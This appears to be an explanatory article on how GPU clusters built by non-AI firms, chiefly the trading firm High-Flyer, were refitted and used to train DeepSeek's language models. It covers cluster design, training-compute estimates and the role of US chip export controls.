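# Computing hardware accumulated by non-AI firms and its later use in frontier AI

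## What training a large model requires, and how hardware bought for another purpose can serve

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at the time of their release, are trained on clusters of thousands of specialised chips. AI developers and cloud companies own most of these clusters. Some firms in other industries have also built very large clusters, for trading, cryptocurrency mining, video ranking or driver assistance. Part of that hardware, or the sites and skills that came with it, was later used to train general-purpose AI. The best-known case is High-Flyer, a Chinese quantitative trading firm (one that trades using statistical models), which bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021 and founded the AI developer DeepSeek in 2023.

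Here, a "non-AI firm" is one whose main business, when it bought the hardware, was not developing or selling general-purpose AI models or the capacity to train them. The definition refers to the time of purchase because several of these firms have since gone into AI.

### What a training run needs

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, the program processes text in short pieces called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word according to *Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). It predicts the next token, and a correction procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. A GPU (graphics processing unit, also called an accelerator) suits this work because it does many multiplications in parallel. The survey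 *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives this as the reason GPUs became the standard training chip.

Some fast chips are unsuitable for training large models. To decide which chips to count in a dataset of about 500 large AI systems, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, looked for short number formats (such as 16 bits per number), circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, and memory fast enough to keep those circuits busy. Short formats lose some accuracy, which training tolerates, but let a chip do more operations per second. China's scientific supercomputers TianHe-2A and Sunway TaihuLight calculate in long, precise formats and have no 16-bit mode, so An, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, judged them unsuitable for training neural networks.

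Memory is the next constraint. LLaMA 65B, a Meta model with 65 billion parameters, takes up 130 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while the larger version of the A100 holds 80 gigabytes. Training also needs memory for the corrections and a running record of past ones. Engineers therefore split a model across many GPUs, which must exchange partial results at every step. A cluster is a set of GPUs joined by a fast network for one such task. Its interconnect, the links inside and between its servers, limits how many GPUs can usefully train one model.

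Soofi S, a German and English model, was trained on a cluster with a typical layout. According to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), its developers used up to 64 servers with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs each. Nvidia's NVLink connects the eight GPUs inside each server. InfiniBand, a slower network, connects the servers to each other, with one 400-gigabit-per-second port for every GPU. The developers arranged the computation so that the heaviest data exchanges stayed inside the servers.

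A firm that bought GPUs for smaller jobs may have saved money on these links. It can replace an inadequate network later, but it cannot add matrix circuits to a finished chip. Pilz and colleagues, relying on a figure from the cloud provider Lepton AI, estimate that replacing the network costs roughly 10 to 20 per cent of the price of the whole system.

Storage, power and staffing become harder to manage as a training run grows. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used up to 16,384 H100 GPUs to train its largest Llama 3 model. The storage system held 240 petabytes on 7,500 servers, partly because the run had to save its state often. All the GPUs worked in step, so one failure could force the whole job to restart, and one slow chip could hold up thousands of others. Over 54 days Meta counted 466 interruptions, more than eight a day, of which 419 were unexpected. Because Meta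 had written software that found faults and resumed the run, engineers had to intervene substantially only three times, and the cluster still spent over 90 per cent of the time on useful training.

The chips drew up to 700 watts each, or about 11.5 megawatts together. The usual allowances for servers and cooling roughly double that. When all the GPUs paused or resumed at once, the data centre's load changed by tens of megawatts.

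### How to count training compute

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a chip's peak FLOP/s is the number of such operations it could do each second if nothing held it up. Training compute is the total FLOP spent on one model. Anyone who knows the hardware can estimate it as follows:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

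Utilisation is the share of the theoretical speed that the run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so the share is well below one. Meta reached 38 to 43 per cent with Llama 3. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, who set out this method, suggested assuming 30 per cent for language models, though they were unsure of the best value. In its methods page *Estimation*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large runs.

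An outsider who knows the model but not the hardware can use a rule of thumb instead, which *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) made standard:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is roughly the number of operations each parameter takes part in for every token. Making the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out the corrections takes about four more operations.

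Under the rule, training a hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters on one trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^22, FLOP. If the owner has 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s, and runs them at 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster delivers 1.2 × 10^17 useful FLOP per second and finishes in 500,000 seconds, a little under six days.

The two methods can also be checked against each other. Meta trained LLaMA 65B on 1.4 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb took 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It used 2,048 A100s for about 21 days, so each chip must have averaged about 147 trillion FLOP/s. An and colleagues measured 263 trillion on Nvidia's own A100 server when the chip was only multiplying matrices. The run therefore achieved a little over half the speed of that easy test and a smaller share of the chip's theoretical peak, which is about what a well-run job should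 achieve.

The rule has become harder to apply since 2020 because many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. Epoch AI counts only that active fraction. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection's model Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, and Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. With the active count, the rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for that stage of training.

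The other complication is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) keeps the factor of six for ordinary training but counts this stage separately, because generating the attempts also uses compute. This stage can use a lot of it. Reflection ran it on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs for four weeks, or up to seven million GPU-hours, while training Soofi S in full took about 253,000 GPU-hours on the somewhat older B200.

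All these figures are far below those for the largest training runs. Epoch AI lists the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take the hypothetical 1,000-chip cluster some 130 years. It also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of the leading AI clusters doubled every nine months between 2019 and early 2025. At the end of that period the largest cluster, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and needed about 300 megawatts of power.

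On that trend, a cluster that matches the world's best when it is bought, and is never expanded, has about a sixteenth of the leading cluster's speed three years later. It is still useful for smaller models, for experiments and for repeating what used to be frontier work. But others can now do that work much faster. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month, whereas OpenAI needed 90 to 100 days for the original.

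### Why other industries bought similar chips

The five best-resourced frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to a tentative estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest includes compute used by smaller language-model developers and for a great deal of machine learning unrelated to chatbots.

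Trading firms fit statistical models to long records of prices and orders. Video and social platforms train models to predict what each user will watch next. Carmakers train networks to recognise roads, vehicles and pedestrians in camera footage, and Tesla even designed its own training computer, Dojo. All of this work is matrix arithmetic on large datasets, so the same GPUs suit it. But the models were mostly small. An and colleagues note that popular image and text models from before the boom in large language models had under a billion parameters and needed modest amounts of memory. Buyers in those years had little reason to pay for the best links between chips.

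They also note that cloud fees for heavy use, such as training models every day, can add up to the price of a dedicated cluster over about two years, which is a reason to buy rather than rent.

Cryptocurrency miners bought GPUs for reasons unrelated to machine learning. They compete to solve a numerical puzzle by trial and error, and GPUs were well suited to the puzzle used by Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network. Each card could search independently, so mining rigs needed almost no interconnect. In 2022 Ethereum replaced mining with another way of confirming transactions, and The Block later reported that the mining firm Xive was among those hoping to use idle rigs for AI.

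Bitcoin miners could not do the same with their machines. They use ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), chips built to compute only a scrambling function called SHA-256. The Antminer S19, a common model, does this 82 trillion times a second, according to Fidelity's *How Bitdeer Is Transforming Bitcoin Mining Machines*, but this figure is not comparable to a GPU's speed rating. Because the function is set in the wiring, no program can make the chip multiply matrices, so it cannot train a model. Chip designers had treated the jobs as distinct for years. *Extreme Datacenter Specialization*, for example, presents separate designs for bitcoin mining, video conversion and deep learning.

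Apart from the bitcoin miners, most of these firms already used machine learning before they or their partners worked with a general-purpose model, so the line between AI and non-AI firms is blurred. Meta is especially hard to classify. It ran a respected AI laboratory for years while its income came from advertising, and the systems that rank Instagram posts are now large transformers, the same family of model as a chatbot. Classifying firms by their main business when they bought the hardware is crude, but an outside observer can do it. This test also includes some firms whose hardware was not repurposed. Deutsche Telekom is a telephone company, but the cloud on which Soofi S ran was an AI facility from the start.

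### From a holding to a frontier model

Hardware bought for another purpose can serve frontier AI in three ways. The simplest is for the owner to train its own models on it. Meta did this with Llama 3, moving training from a research cluster to its production clusters when the runs became too large for the research cluster.

An owner can also pass hardware to an affiliate that works only on AI, as High-Flyer did with DeepSeek. The affiliate then gets chips without raising money from outside investors or finding a cloud provider with spare capacity.

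The owner can also rent or sell capacity to an AI developer with which it has no other tie. This market is very large. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Developers even rent from rivals. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year. An owner that rents or sells capacity this way needs only a site and a service good enough for a demanding tenant, not researchers who can design a model.

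Chips are the most visible hardware that can be reused for AI, but they lose value fastest. Sites and power connections last longer and can be reused even when the chips are not, which is why bitcoin miners are relevant. Fortune (2025) described miners converting warehouses to house AI servers, and an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald told the magazine that the demand probably reflected a shortage of power. The conversion can be expensive. *From Bitcoin to AI*, an analysis by the consultancy Creative Strategies, warns that a miner can switch off racks whenever electricity is expensive, while a training run across thousands of GPUs cannot be stopped so easily, and that miners' electrical systems rarely meet the required standard.

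Software can be reused for AI training more easily than one might expect. Meta's storage for Llama 3 ran on its general-purpose file system. The staff who ran the software are useful too, since someone has to work out why a job stalled, but their experience has limits. Meta found 16,000 GPUs in lockstep harder to run than much larger clusters of ordinary processors. Cash is the hardest contribution to trace. A profitable trading firm can pay for new chips long after its first cluster is out of date, and in that case the old GPUs are a poor measure of how much the firm contributed to the AI developer.

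## High-Flyer: why a trading firm bought 10,000 GPUs and how it refitted them

High-Flyer is a hedge fund in Hangzhou that uses computer models to trade Chinese shares. Liang Wenfeng, who had studied AI at Zhejiang University, co-founded it in 2015, and by 2021 it managed about 100 billion yuan (roughly $14 billion). Liang owns 55 per cent of the firm and holds 99 per cent of the votes, according to Chinese corporate records cited by Baptista in *High-Flyer, the AI quant fund behind China's DeepSeek*. Other executives own the rest.

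### From one card to 10,000

Liang told the journalist 于 (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, that the firm went from one GPU to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. At first its trading models hardly needed GPUs. High-Flyer relied mainly on linear models, which add up weighted market indicators, and ran them on CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in any computer. On 21 October 2016 it took its first live stock position chosen by a neural network running on GPUs, and by the end of 2017 almost all its strategies used AI. Training then outgrew a single machine, and the firm decided it needed a cluster.

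High-Flyer set up a research company, High-Flyer AI, in 2019 and began building Fire-Flyer 1. The cluster started with 500 GPUs on a 200-gigabit-per-second network and grew to 1,100 GPUs in 2020, at a total cost of about 200 million yuan ($28 million). Liang's figure of 1,000 GPUs for 2019 is therefore probably the rounded size of the cluster the firm finished in 2020.

Fire-Flyer 1 is unlikely to have consisted entirely of A100s, although Baptista reports that it did. Nvidia did not announce the A100 until May 2020, and 于 dates High-Flyer's first A100 to 2021. The firm itself mentions only "accelerator cards". It retired the cluster after 18 months. Liang said that replacing the firm's old cards had not cost much because they had sold for good prices second-hand.

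Fire-Flyer 2 cost 1 billion yuan, or about $138 million. An and colleagues, the engineers who described the cluster in 2024, say it was built in 2021 with 10,000 A100s. Probably not all of them were running that year, since High-Flyer reports an expansion in 2022 that doubled the capacity of the first phase. The firm also logged 56.74 million GPU-hours in 2022, an average of about 6,500 busy GPUs. A full cluster of 10,000 would have logged at least 84 million at the occupancy High-Flyer reports, which is 96 per cent or more. These figures are consistent with a cluster that began 2022 at about half its final size.

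In May 2023, Yu (于) cited an estimate by the magazine Caijing that no more than five Chinese companies owned over 10,000 GPUs. Apart from High-Flyer, they were large technology companies.

### Trading or general AI research

Liang denied that High-Flyer bought the GPUs for trading. When 于 asked whether the cluster was for predicting prices, he answered that purely quantitative investing would need only "a few cards". The main reason, he said, was curiosity about the limits of AI. He said that for people in the field, a new era had begun in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet beat all rivals at recognising images, and that OpenAI's GPT-3 had made it clear in 2020 that progress would take a lot of computing power.

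There are reasons to be careful with this account. Liang gave it in May 2023, a month after High-Flyer had announced a new group, later DeepSeek, to pursue artificial general intelligence. He was recruiting researchers and talking to possible funders, and a long-standing passion for AI was a more appealing explanation to both than spare capacity on a trading cluster. One of his examples of research "outside of investing" was also related to trading: the search for a single framework to describe the whole financial market.

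"A few cards" is also hard to reconcile with High-Flyer's published account of its history. The firm said it built its first cluster because of a "computing power bottleneck", as its models had become too complex to train on one machine. Baptista, who reviewed the firm's websites and social media posts, likewise writes that the chips supported an AI-based investment strategy. But a fund has a motive for telling clients that its expensive computers help it invest.

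Evidence from before DeepSeek existed is more useful, because nobody was yet trying to explain a famous AI laboratory. Trading evidently did not use all of Fire-Flyer 2's capacity. In 2022 High-Flyer gave 15.33 million GPU-hours, 27 per cent of the year's total, to what it called research support, using capacity that would otherwise have been idle. Anyone could apply for an account on the cluster, according to *开始使用 hfai* (2022), High-Flyer's guide for new users.

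The firm's engineers were also working on language models by then. On 6 December 2022, *haiscale* (小杞, 2022) published a set of High-Flyer's tools for training one model across many GPUs. The engineers had tested the tools on GPT-2 Medium, an OpenAI language model with about 350 million parameters, and the article also gave advice on dividing a model as large as GPT-3. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days earlier, so the work must have begun before the boom that followed.

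*Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) cites a Financial Times report in which one of Liang's business partners recalled that, when they first met, Liang talked about a 10,000-chip cluster "to train his own models". The partner did not take him seriously and thought only giants such as ByteDance and Alibaba could do that. This supports Liang's version, though the partner was speaking with hindsight and "his own models" is vague.

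The hardware is evidence that Liang did not buy it in anticipation of the language-model boom. An and colleagues explain that they designed Fire-Flyer 2 mainly for the smaller networks common in 2021. They chose a version of the A100 that is poorly suited to large language models, whereas someone planning to copy GPT-3 would have bought different servers.

Trading explains Fire-Flyer 1 well, but it is a poor explanation for a cluster nine times as large. Liang most likely wanted a general AI research facility that the fund could afford and would also use. High-Flyer's published totals do not separate trading research from other work, so it is unknown how much of the work served the fund.

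### How the firm could act early

The fund's income paid for the hardware. Fire-Flyer 2 cost the equivalent of 1 per cent of the assets under management, but those assets belonged to clients, and the firm could spend only its own earnings. These were evidently ample, since in 2022 High-Flyer gave 221 million yuan to charity, more than Fire-Flyer 1 had cost. Liang later said the firm could redirect such donations to AI research if necessary.

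Liang also did not have to persuade anyone outside the firm. He told an interviewer that when he approached venture capital funds in 2023, many had doubts about paying for research because they wanted products soon and a way to sell their stake. Such investors would probably have been even less willing to pay for 10,000 GPUs in 2021, when, by Liang's account, most people could not understand the project.

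High-Flyer had also learned to run its own machines. It kept its first few hundred cards in a commercial data centre, then built its own server room when the data centre could no longer meet its needs. It tested and planned for the A100 early, which Liang says is why it had the chip before some cloud companies. He says those companies waited until 2022 to build facilities for large-scale training, when developers of self-driving cars wanted to rent them and could pay.

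Liang put electricity and maintenance at about 1 per cent of the hardware's cost per year, which would be 10 million yuan for Fire-Flyer 2. An and colleagues report that the cluster draws just over 3 megawatts, or at least 26 million kilowatt-hours a year, so even with no repair costs, his figure would require power at less than 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour. A figure nearer 2 per cent is more plausible. Even so, once the firm had paid for the GPUs, it cost little to keep them running while it worked out what else to do with them.

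### The design of Fire-Flyer 2

Nvidia sold the A100 in two forms. One is a module for servers such as Nvidia's own DGX-A100, in which fast NVLink connections join all eight GPUs. The other is a card that fits a PCIe slot, the standard socket for adding hardware to a computer. It is cheaper and uses less power, but it is somewhat slower, and without extra parts it can reach the other GPUs only through the server's ordinary PCIe connections. High-Flyer bought the cards, in the version with 40 gigabytes of memory, and put eight in each of about 1,250 servers. An and colleagues compare the result with a cluster of the same size made of DGX servers:

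| | Fire-Flyer 2 | DGX-A100 cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Network cards per server (200 gigabits per second each) | 1 | 9 |
| Main memory per server | 512 GB | 2,048 GB |
| Measured speed per GPU, 16-bit matrix multiplication | 220 trillion FLOP/s | 263 trillion FLOP/s |
| Power per server | 2,500 watts | 4,200 watts |
| Network switches | 122 | 1,320 |
| Price of servers (relative units) | 11,250 | 19,000 |
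| Price of network (relative units) | 350 | 4,000 |
| Total price (relative units) | 11,600 | 23,000 |

High-Flyer got about 83 per cent of the speed for half the price. About two thirds of the saving came from the servers and the rest from the network.

The network was cheap mainly because it had few connections. Switches, the devices that pass data between servers, came with 40 ports each. Engineers usually arrange them in layers, with servers plugged into the bottom layer and the layers above linking the bottom switches to each other. A DGX cluster of this size needs about 10,000 connections and three layers because every server has nine network cards. High-Flyer used one card per server and needed about 1,600 connections, including those for storage.

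Two layers of 40-port switches can serve at most 800 connections, so the engineers built two networks of that size and joined them with a small number of links. Each network serves about 600 GPU servers. The storage servers have two network cards, one for each network, so every GPU can read the same data. The scheduling software lets only one job at a time use servers on both networks, and arranges the work so that only one pair of servers has to communicate between them. The design was ingenious but saved little, because a conventional three-layer network for the same servers would have raised the total price by only about 2 per cent.

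A DGX is also an expensive baseline. Nvidia designed it for the most demanding work, and a buyer in 2021 could have chosen something in between. The 83 per cent figure measures matrix multiplication on a single GPU, so it excludes the time GPUs lose waiting for each other, which depends on the model.

A small model fits in the memory of one GPU, so each GPU can hold a complete copy and work on different examples, a method called data parallelism. In each step, every GPU computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter. The GPUs add their gradients together and all make the same adjustment, so the copies stay identical. They need to exchange only one number per parameter in each step. At two bytes per number, that is less than two gigabytes for a model with under a billion parameters, and much of the transfer can happen while the GPUs are still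 calculating. An and colleagues found that for such work a single network card could carry the traffic of all eight GPUs as well as the data from storage.

Large language models are much harder on the connections, because one GPU cannot hold everything needed to train them. Even a 13-billion-parameter model takes up 26 of a card's 40 gigabytes before training starts. Engineers have two common ways to split such a model:

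- In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the calculation of each layer, and they must combine their results within every layer. This needs very fast links. NVLink carries 600 gigabytes per second between GPUs, whereas a PCIe slot manages about 27 from a GPU to the CPU.
- In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds a few consecutive layers and passes its output to the next GPU. This involves less data, but the output often has to travel to another server. In Fire-Flyer 2 all eight GPUs had to share one network card for this, which left each with about three gigabytes per second.

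ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had the same problem. It also trained on PCIe cards at first, but when it turned to language models, according to An and colleagues, it built a cluster of over 10,000 GPUs on a design similar to the DGX. High-Flyer instead kept its PCIe cards and adapted them.

### Adding up gradients on the CPU

Even data parallelism ran poorly on these servers with Nvidia's standard communication library, NCCL. NCCL can arrange the GPUs in a ring and pass the gradients around it. With *n* GPUs, every piece of data makes 2*n* − 1 hops, and each hop uses the outgoing connection of one GPU and the incoming connection of another. On average, each GPU's PCIe connection carries (2*n* − 1)/*n* times the volume of the gradients, or almost twice.

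High-Flyer's engineers wrote a replacement called HFReduce, which the firm was already offering to users of the cluster in April 2022. An and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Each GPU copies its gradients to the server's main memory, one chunk at a time.
2. The CPU adds up the gradients from the eight GPUs.
3. The servers exchange these sums over the network. They are arranged like the branches of a tree, so that partial sums travel towards the root and the grand total travels back.
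4. Each server copies the total back to its GPUs.

The gradients now cross each PCIe connection once in each direction, about half the traffic of the ring. A separate part of the GPU does the copying, so the circuits that train the model can keep calculating, whereas NCCL has to use some of those circuits for its additions.

In tests on 16 to 1,440 GPUs, with 186 mebibytes of data (enough for the gradients of a model with just under 100 million parameters), HFReduce moved 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes per second between servers, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 for NCCL. Training VGG16, an older image-recognition model, took half as long with HFReduce as it did with NCCL in PyTorch, the standard training software.

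HFReduce's advantage over NCCL depends on the hardware. After consulting engineers at AMD and Nvidia, An and colleagues traced much of NCCL's weakness to the AMD processors in their servers, which lack a feature that speeds up transfers between GPUs and network cards. On a DGX, where NVLink carries most of the data between GPUs, routing it through the CPU would make little sense.

The speed of main memory limits HFReduce. For each gigabyte of gradients per GPU, the server writes eight gigabytes to memory as the copies arrive, reads those eight and writes one sum, moves five more for the network exchange, and reads two to send the total back. This adds up to 24 gigabytes of memory traffic, so memory that handles 320 gigabytes per second can support at most 320/24, or about 13.3 gigabytes of gradients per second. An and colleagues thought 12 was realistic but measured only slightly over 8,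 because two of the eight GPUs share a connection to the CPU.

### The refit for language models

HFReduce was enough as long as every model fitted on one GPU. High-Flyer had built the original servers without NVLink to save money and avoid faults, but had left room to add it. When demand for language models grew, the engineers fitted NVLink bridges, which connect two neighbouring cards at 600 gigabytes per second.

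Two GPUs could now share the work of each layer efficiently. The bridges also relieved the memory bottleneck in HFReduce, because each pair of GPUs could add its gradients together before sending them to the CPU. Speeds between servers rose to over 10 gigabytes per second. But the bridges connect GPUs only in pairs, while all eight GPUs in a DGX can exchange data at full speed, so a layer can be spread over all eight.

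Over one year An and colleagues logged 12,970 GPU errors, of which 5,521 (43 per cent) were NVLink errors. They blame the large number of bridge connectors across thousands of GPUs. But clusters with built-in NVLink have similar problems. In a study they cite of another language-model cluster, NVLink accounted for 54 of 103 failures.

The single network card needed a different fix, a scheduling change that left the hardware as it was. If the eight GPUs in a server all work on the same pipeline stage in step, they finish together and all have output to send at once. The engineers assigned the GPUs to different copies of the model and staggered the copies, so that the GPUs took turns using the card.

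Much of the other software already existed. In December 2022, 小杞 published tools that offered three ways to schedule a pipeline. The simplest runs all the examples forward through the model before computing any gradients. The second alternates between forward passes and gradient computation, which saves memory, and 小杞 recommended it for medium-sized models. The third cuts the model into smaller pieces and gives each GPU several of them, which suits a model on the scale of GPT-3. Another tool moved intermediate results to the CPU's memory when a GPU ran short of its own.

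High-Flyer had also written its own version of fully sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU stores only a fraction of the parameters and collects the rest from the other GPUs just before using them. An and colleagues report that this version trained GPT-2 Medium in little more than half the time PyTorch's version took.

An and colleagues attribute the software for the refit to several dozen in-house developers, who cost a small fraction of the price of the servers. Without such a team, a firm with the same 10,000 GPUs would have had much less use for them.

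### Sharing the cluster

High-Flyer ran Fire-Flyer 2 as a shared facility on which many people trained models. A scheduling program, the HAI Platform, controlled which jobs ran and could interrupt one to make room for another, provided the user had written the job to support interruption. When signaled to stop, the job saved a checkpoint containing its parameters and other records, notified the cluster, and later resumed from the same point when its turn came. The platform allocated whole servers and encouraged users to run on many GPUs at once.

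An and colleagues credit this system with 99 per cent utilisation. High-Flyer's *Empowered, Inspired and Enabled by AI* gives figures for February 2022 of 96 per cent for the cluster and 85 per cent for the GPUs. These figures measure how much of the time the hardware was busy, not what share of its theoretical speed a training run achieved.

The same machinery was also useful for language models, whose training runs last weeks or months and inevitably run into hardware faults. The engineers saved a checkpoint every five minutes, so a failure lost at most five minutes of work. Saving this often was practical because High-Flyer's own file system, 3FS, could write a checkpoint in a few seconds. It ran on 180 storage servers with 2,880 solid-state drives, which could deliver eight terabytes per second. Every week a program also tested each server and took faulty ones out of service. An and colleagues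 found that some GPUs made arithmetic mistakes or corrupted data without reporting an error, which made these faults hard to catch and sometimes ruined a training run.

### How well the refitted cluster trained language models

An and colleagues tested the refitted cluster on DeepSeekMoE-16B, an early DeepSeek model with 16 billion parameters. One training step took 79.6 seconds on 40 GPUs and 6.5 seconds on 640. Sixteen times as many GPUs did the work 12.2 times as fast, a parallel efficiency of 76 per cent. Most of the loss came between 320 and 640 GPUs. Efficiency was still 93 per cent at 320, but doubling the number to 640 cut the time per step by only 39 per cent, when perfect scaling would have halved it.

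They ran a similar test on LLaMa-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, and report an efficiency of 91 per cent, but their timings imply about 82 per cent. A step took 64.118 seconds on 64 GPUs and 9.717 seconds on 512, so using eight times as many GPUs made it 6.6 times as fast. The same calculation reproduces both of their percentages for DeepSeekMoE-16B, so the 91 per cent is probably a mistake, unless one of the timings is misprinted.

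This kind of efficiency compares the cluster only with itself. The rule of thumb from the previous section (six operations per parameter per token) gives an absolute measure for the LLaMa-13B test. Each step processed 4,096 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 8.4 million tokens, which takes about 6.5 × 10^17 FLOP. On 512 GPUs, that comes to about 131 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. Meta averaged about 147 trillion when it trained LLaMA 65B on 2,048 A100s. The comparison slightly favors High-Flyer, since Meta's model was five times as large and ran on four times as many GPUs, but the result is still good for servers with one network card each. At that speed, 512 of High-Flyer's GPUs could train a 13-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in about two weeks.

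Neither test used more than 7 per cent of the cluster. An and colleagues maintain that a job could run efficiently on all of it, but their largest reported test, with HFReduce, used 1,440 GPUs and measured only communication. On the published evidence, Fire-Flyer 2 was well suited to training many medium-sized models at once, but it is much less certain that it could have trained one very large model on all 10,000 GPUs.

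An and colleagues judge that the cluster met the needs of "early-stage" language models and that the refit had taken PCIe cards about as far as they could go. For their next cluster, they planned one network card for every GPU, as in Nvidia's newer DGX servers, to support mixture-of-experts models. In these models, the GPUs holding different parts of the model constantly send data to one another.

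## DeepSeek: what the trading firm's hardware contributed, and what came later

High-Flyer's engineers wanted every GPU in their next cluster to have its own network card. DeepSeek trained its best-known models on machines of that kind, not on the 10,000 A100s from the trading years. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that DeepSeek trained V3, one of the two models that made DeepSeek well known, on 2,048 H800s, a later Nvidia chip, for a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours. Any contribution the A100s made to V3 was therefore indirect.

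### The chips behind each model

DeepSeek started in 2023 with access to High-Flyer's A100s and soon used H800s as well. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024), which describes a family of coding models with up to 33 billion parameters, mentions clusters of both. In the A100 cluster, NVLink bridges joined the eight GPUs of each server in pairs. This matches Fire-Flyer 2 after its refit and is the most direct published link between the trading firm's hardware and a DeepSeek model. It is unclear how much of the work each cluster did.

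DeepSeek has reported using H800s for its larger models up to R1, including V2, released in May 2024, and V3, released that December. R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, is V3 with further training, much of it reinforcement learning. DeepSeek at first published no hardware figures for this further training. In the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, it reported using 512 H800s for this stage, after using A100s for experiments with a smaller model.

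V4 came out in April 2026 in two sizes. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains the method at length, but its account of pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from text) omits the type of chip and the GPU-hours.

| Model | Published | Parameters active per token | Training chips DeepSeek has reported |
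|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | January 2024 | up to 33 billion | A100 and H800 |
| V2 | May 2024 | 21 billion | H800 |
| V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 2,048 H800s |
| R1 | January 2025 | 37 billion | 512 H800s, for the training added to V3 |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | none given for pre-training |

### What the export rules allowed

DeepSeek switched from A100s to H800s partly because the United States restricted sales of AI chips to China on 7 October 2022. The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of the links between chips. The A100 exceeded both limits, as did the H100, which Nvidia was about to launch.

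According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an early 2025 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a much slower chip from 2017. They also assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip that stayed just inside the rule. But Nvidia's chips contain tiny electrical fuses that it can blow after manufacture to switch off a faulty part. Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their links without reducing their processing power, and sold the modified chips as the A800. The H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, took a little more re-engineering.

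Both chips were legal to sell because they exceeded only one of the limits. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not bar the A800 and H800 until October 2023. In the year between, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though this total includes chips that few people use for AI. CSIS, citing The Information, adds that the two chips were so close to the originals that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while they were on sale.

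Both rules restricted new exports but did not require Chinese owners to give up chips that had already arrived. DeepSeek openly named its A100s and H800s in January 2024, after both rules had taken effect. "Pre-control stock" here means chips delivered to China before a rule barred their sale there. High-Flyer's A100s clearly qualify. The H800s that trained V3 also qualify if they arrived during the year when their sale to China was legal, which is likely given how early DeepSeek was using them.

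High-Flyer founded DeepSeek while the H800 was still on sale, and it already had the money to buy the chip and staff who could run it. A Chinese firm with the same plan a year later could not have lawfully imported the H800 or the A100. CSIS attributes DeepSeek's success "in large part" to the flaw in the first export rule, which allowed H800 sales, and for V3 that seems right. High-Flyer's A100s could not have replaced the H800s, as a calculation shows.

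### Could the A100s have trained V3?

V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb for training compute gives:

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

An A100 has a theoretical peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s. If a training run achieved 30 per cent of that, or about 94 trillion FLOP/s per chip, High-Flyer's 10,000 chips would together deliver 9.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s and finish the run in about 3.5 million seconds, or 41 days.

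The actual pre-training run took longer, using 2.664 million of the GPU-hours, or 54 days on 2,048 chips. Each H800 must have averaged about 343 trillion FLOP/s, and the whole cluster about 7 × 10^17. On paper, then, the trading firm's cluster was a third faster than the one DeepSeek chose.

| Cluster | Speed per GPU (trillion FLOP/s) | Time to pre-train V3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 H800s (the actual run) | 343 | 54 days |
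| 10,000 A100s | 94 (assumed) | 41 days |
| 640 A100s | 94 (assumed) | about 640 days |

The last row uses 640 GPUs because that is the largest language-model test An and colleagues reported on Fire-Flyer 2. Nobody has published an attempt with more, so 640 is not a proven limit. The difference between a month and a half and 21 months comes entirely from how many of the chips can work usefully on one model.

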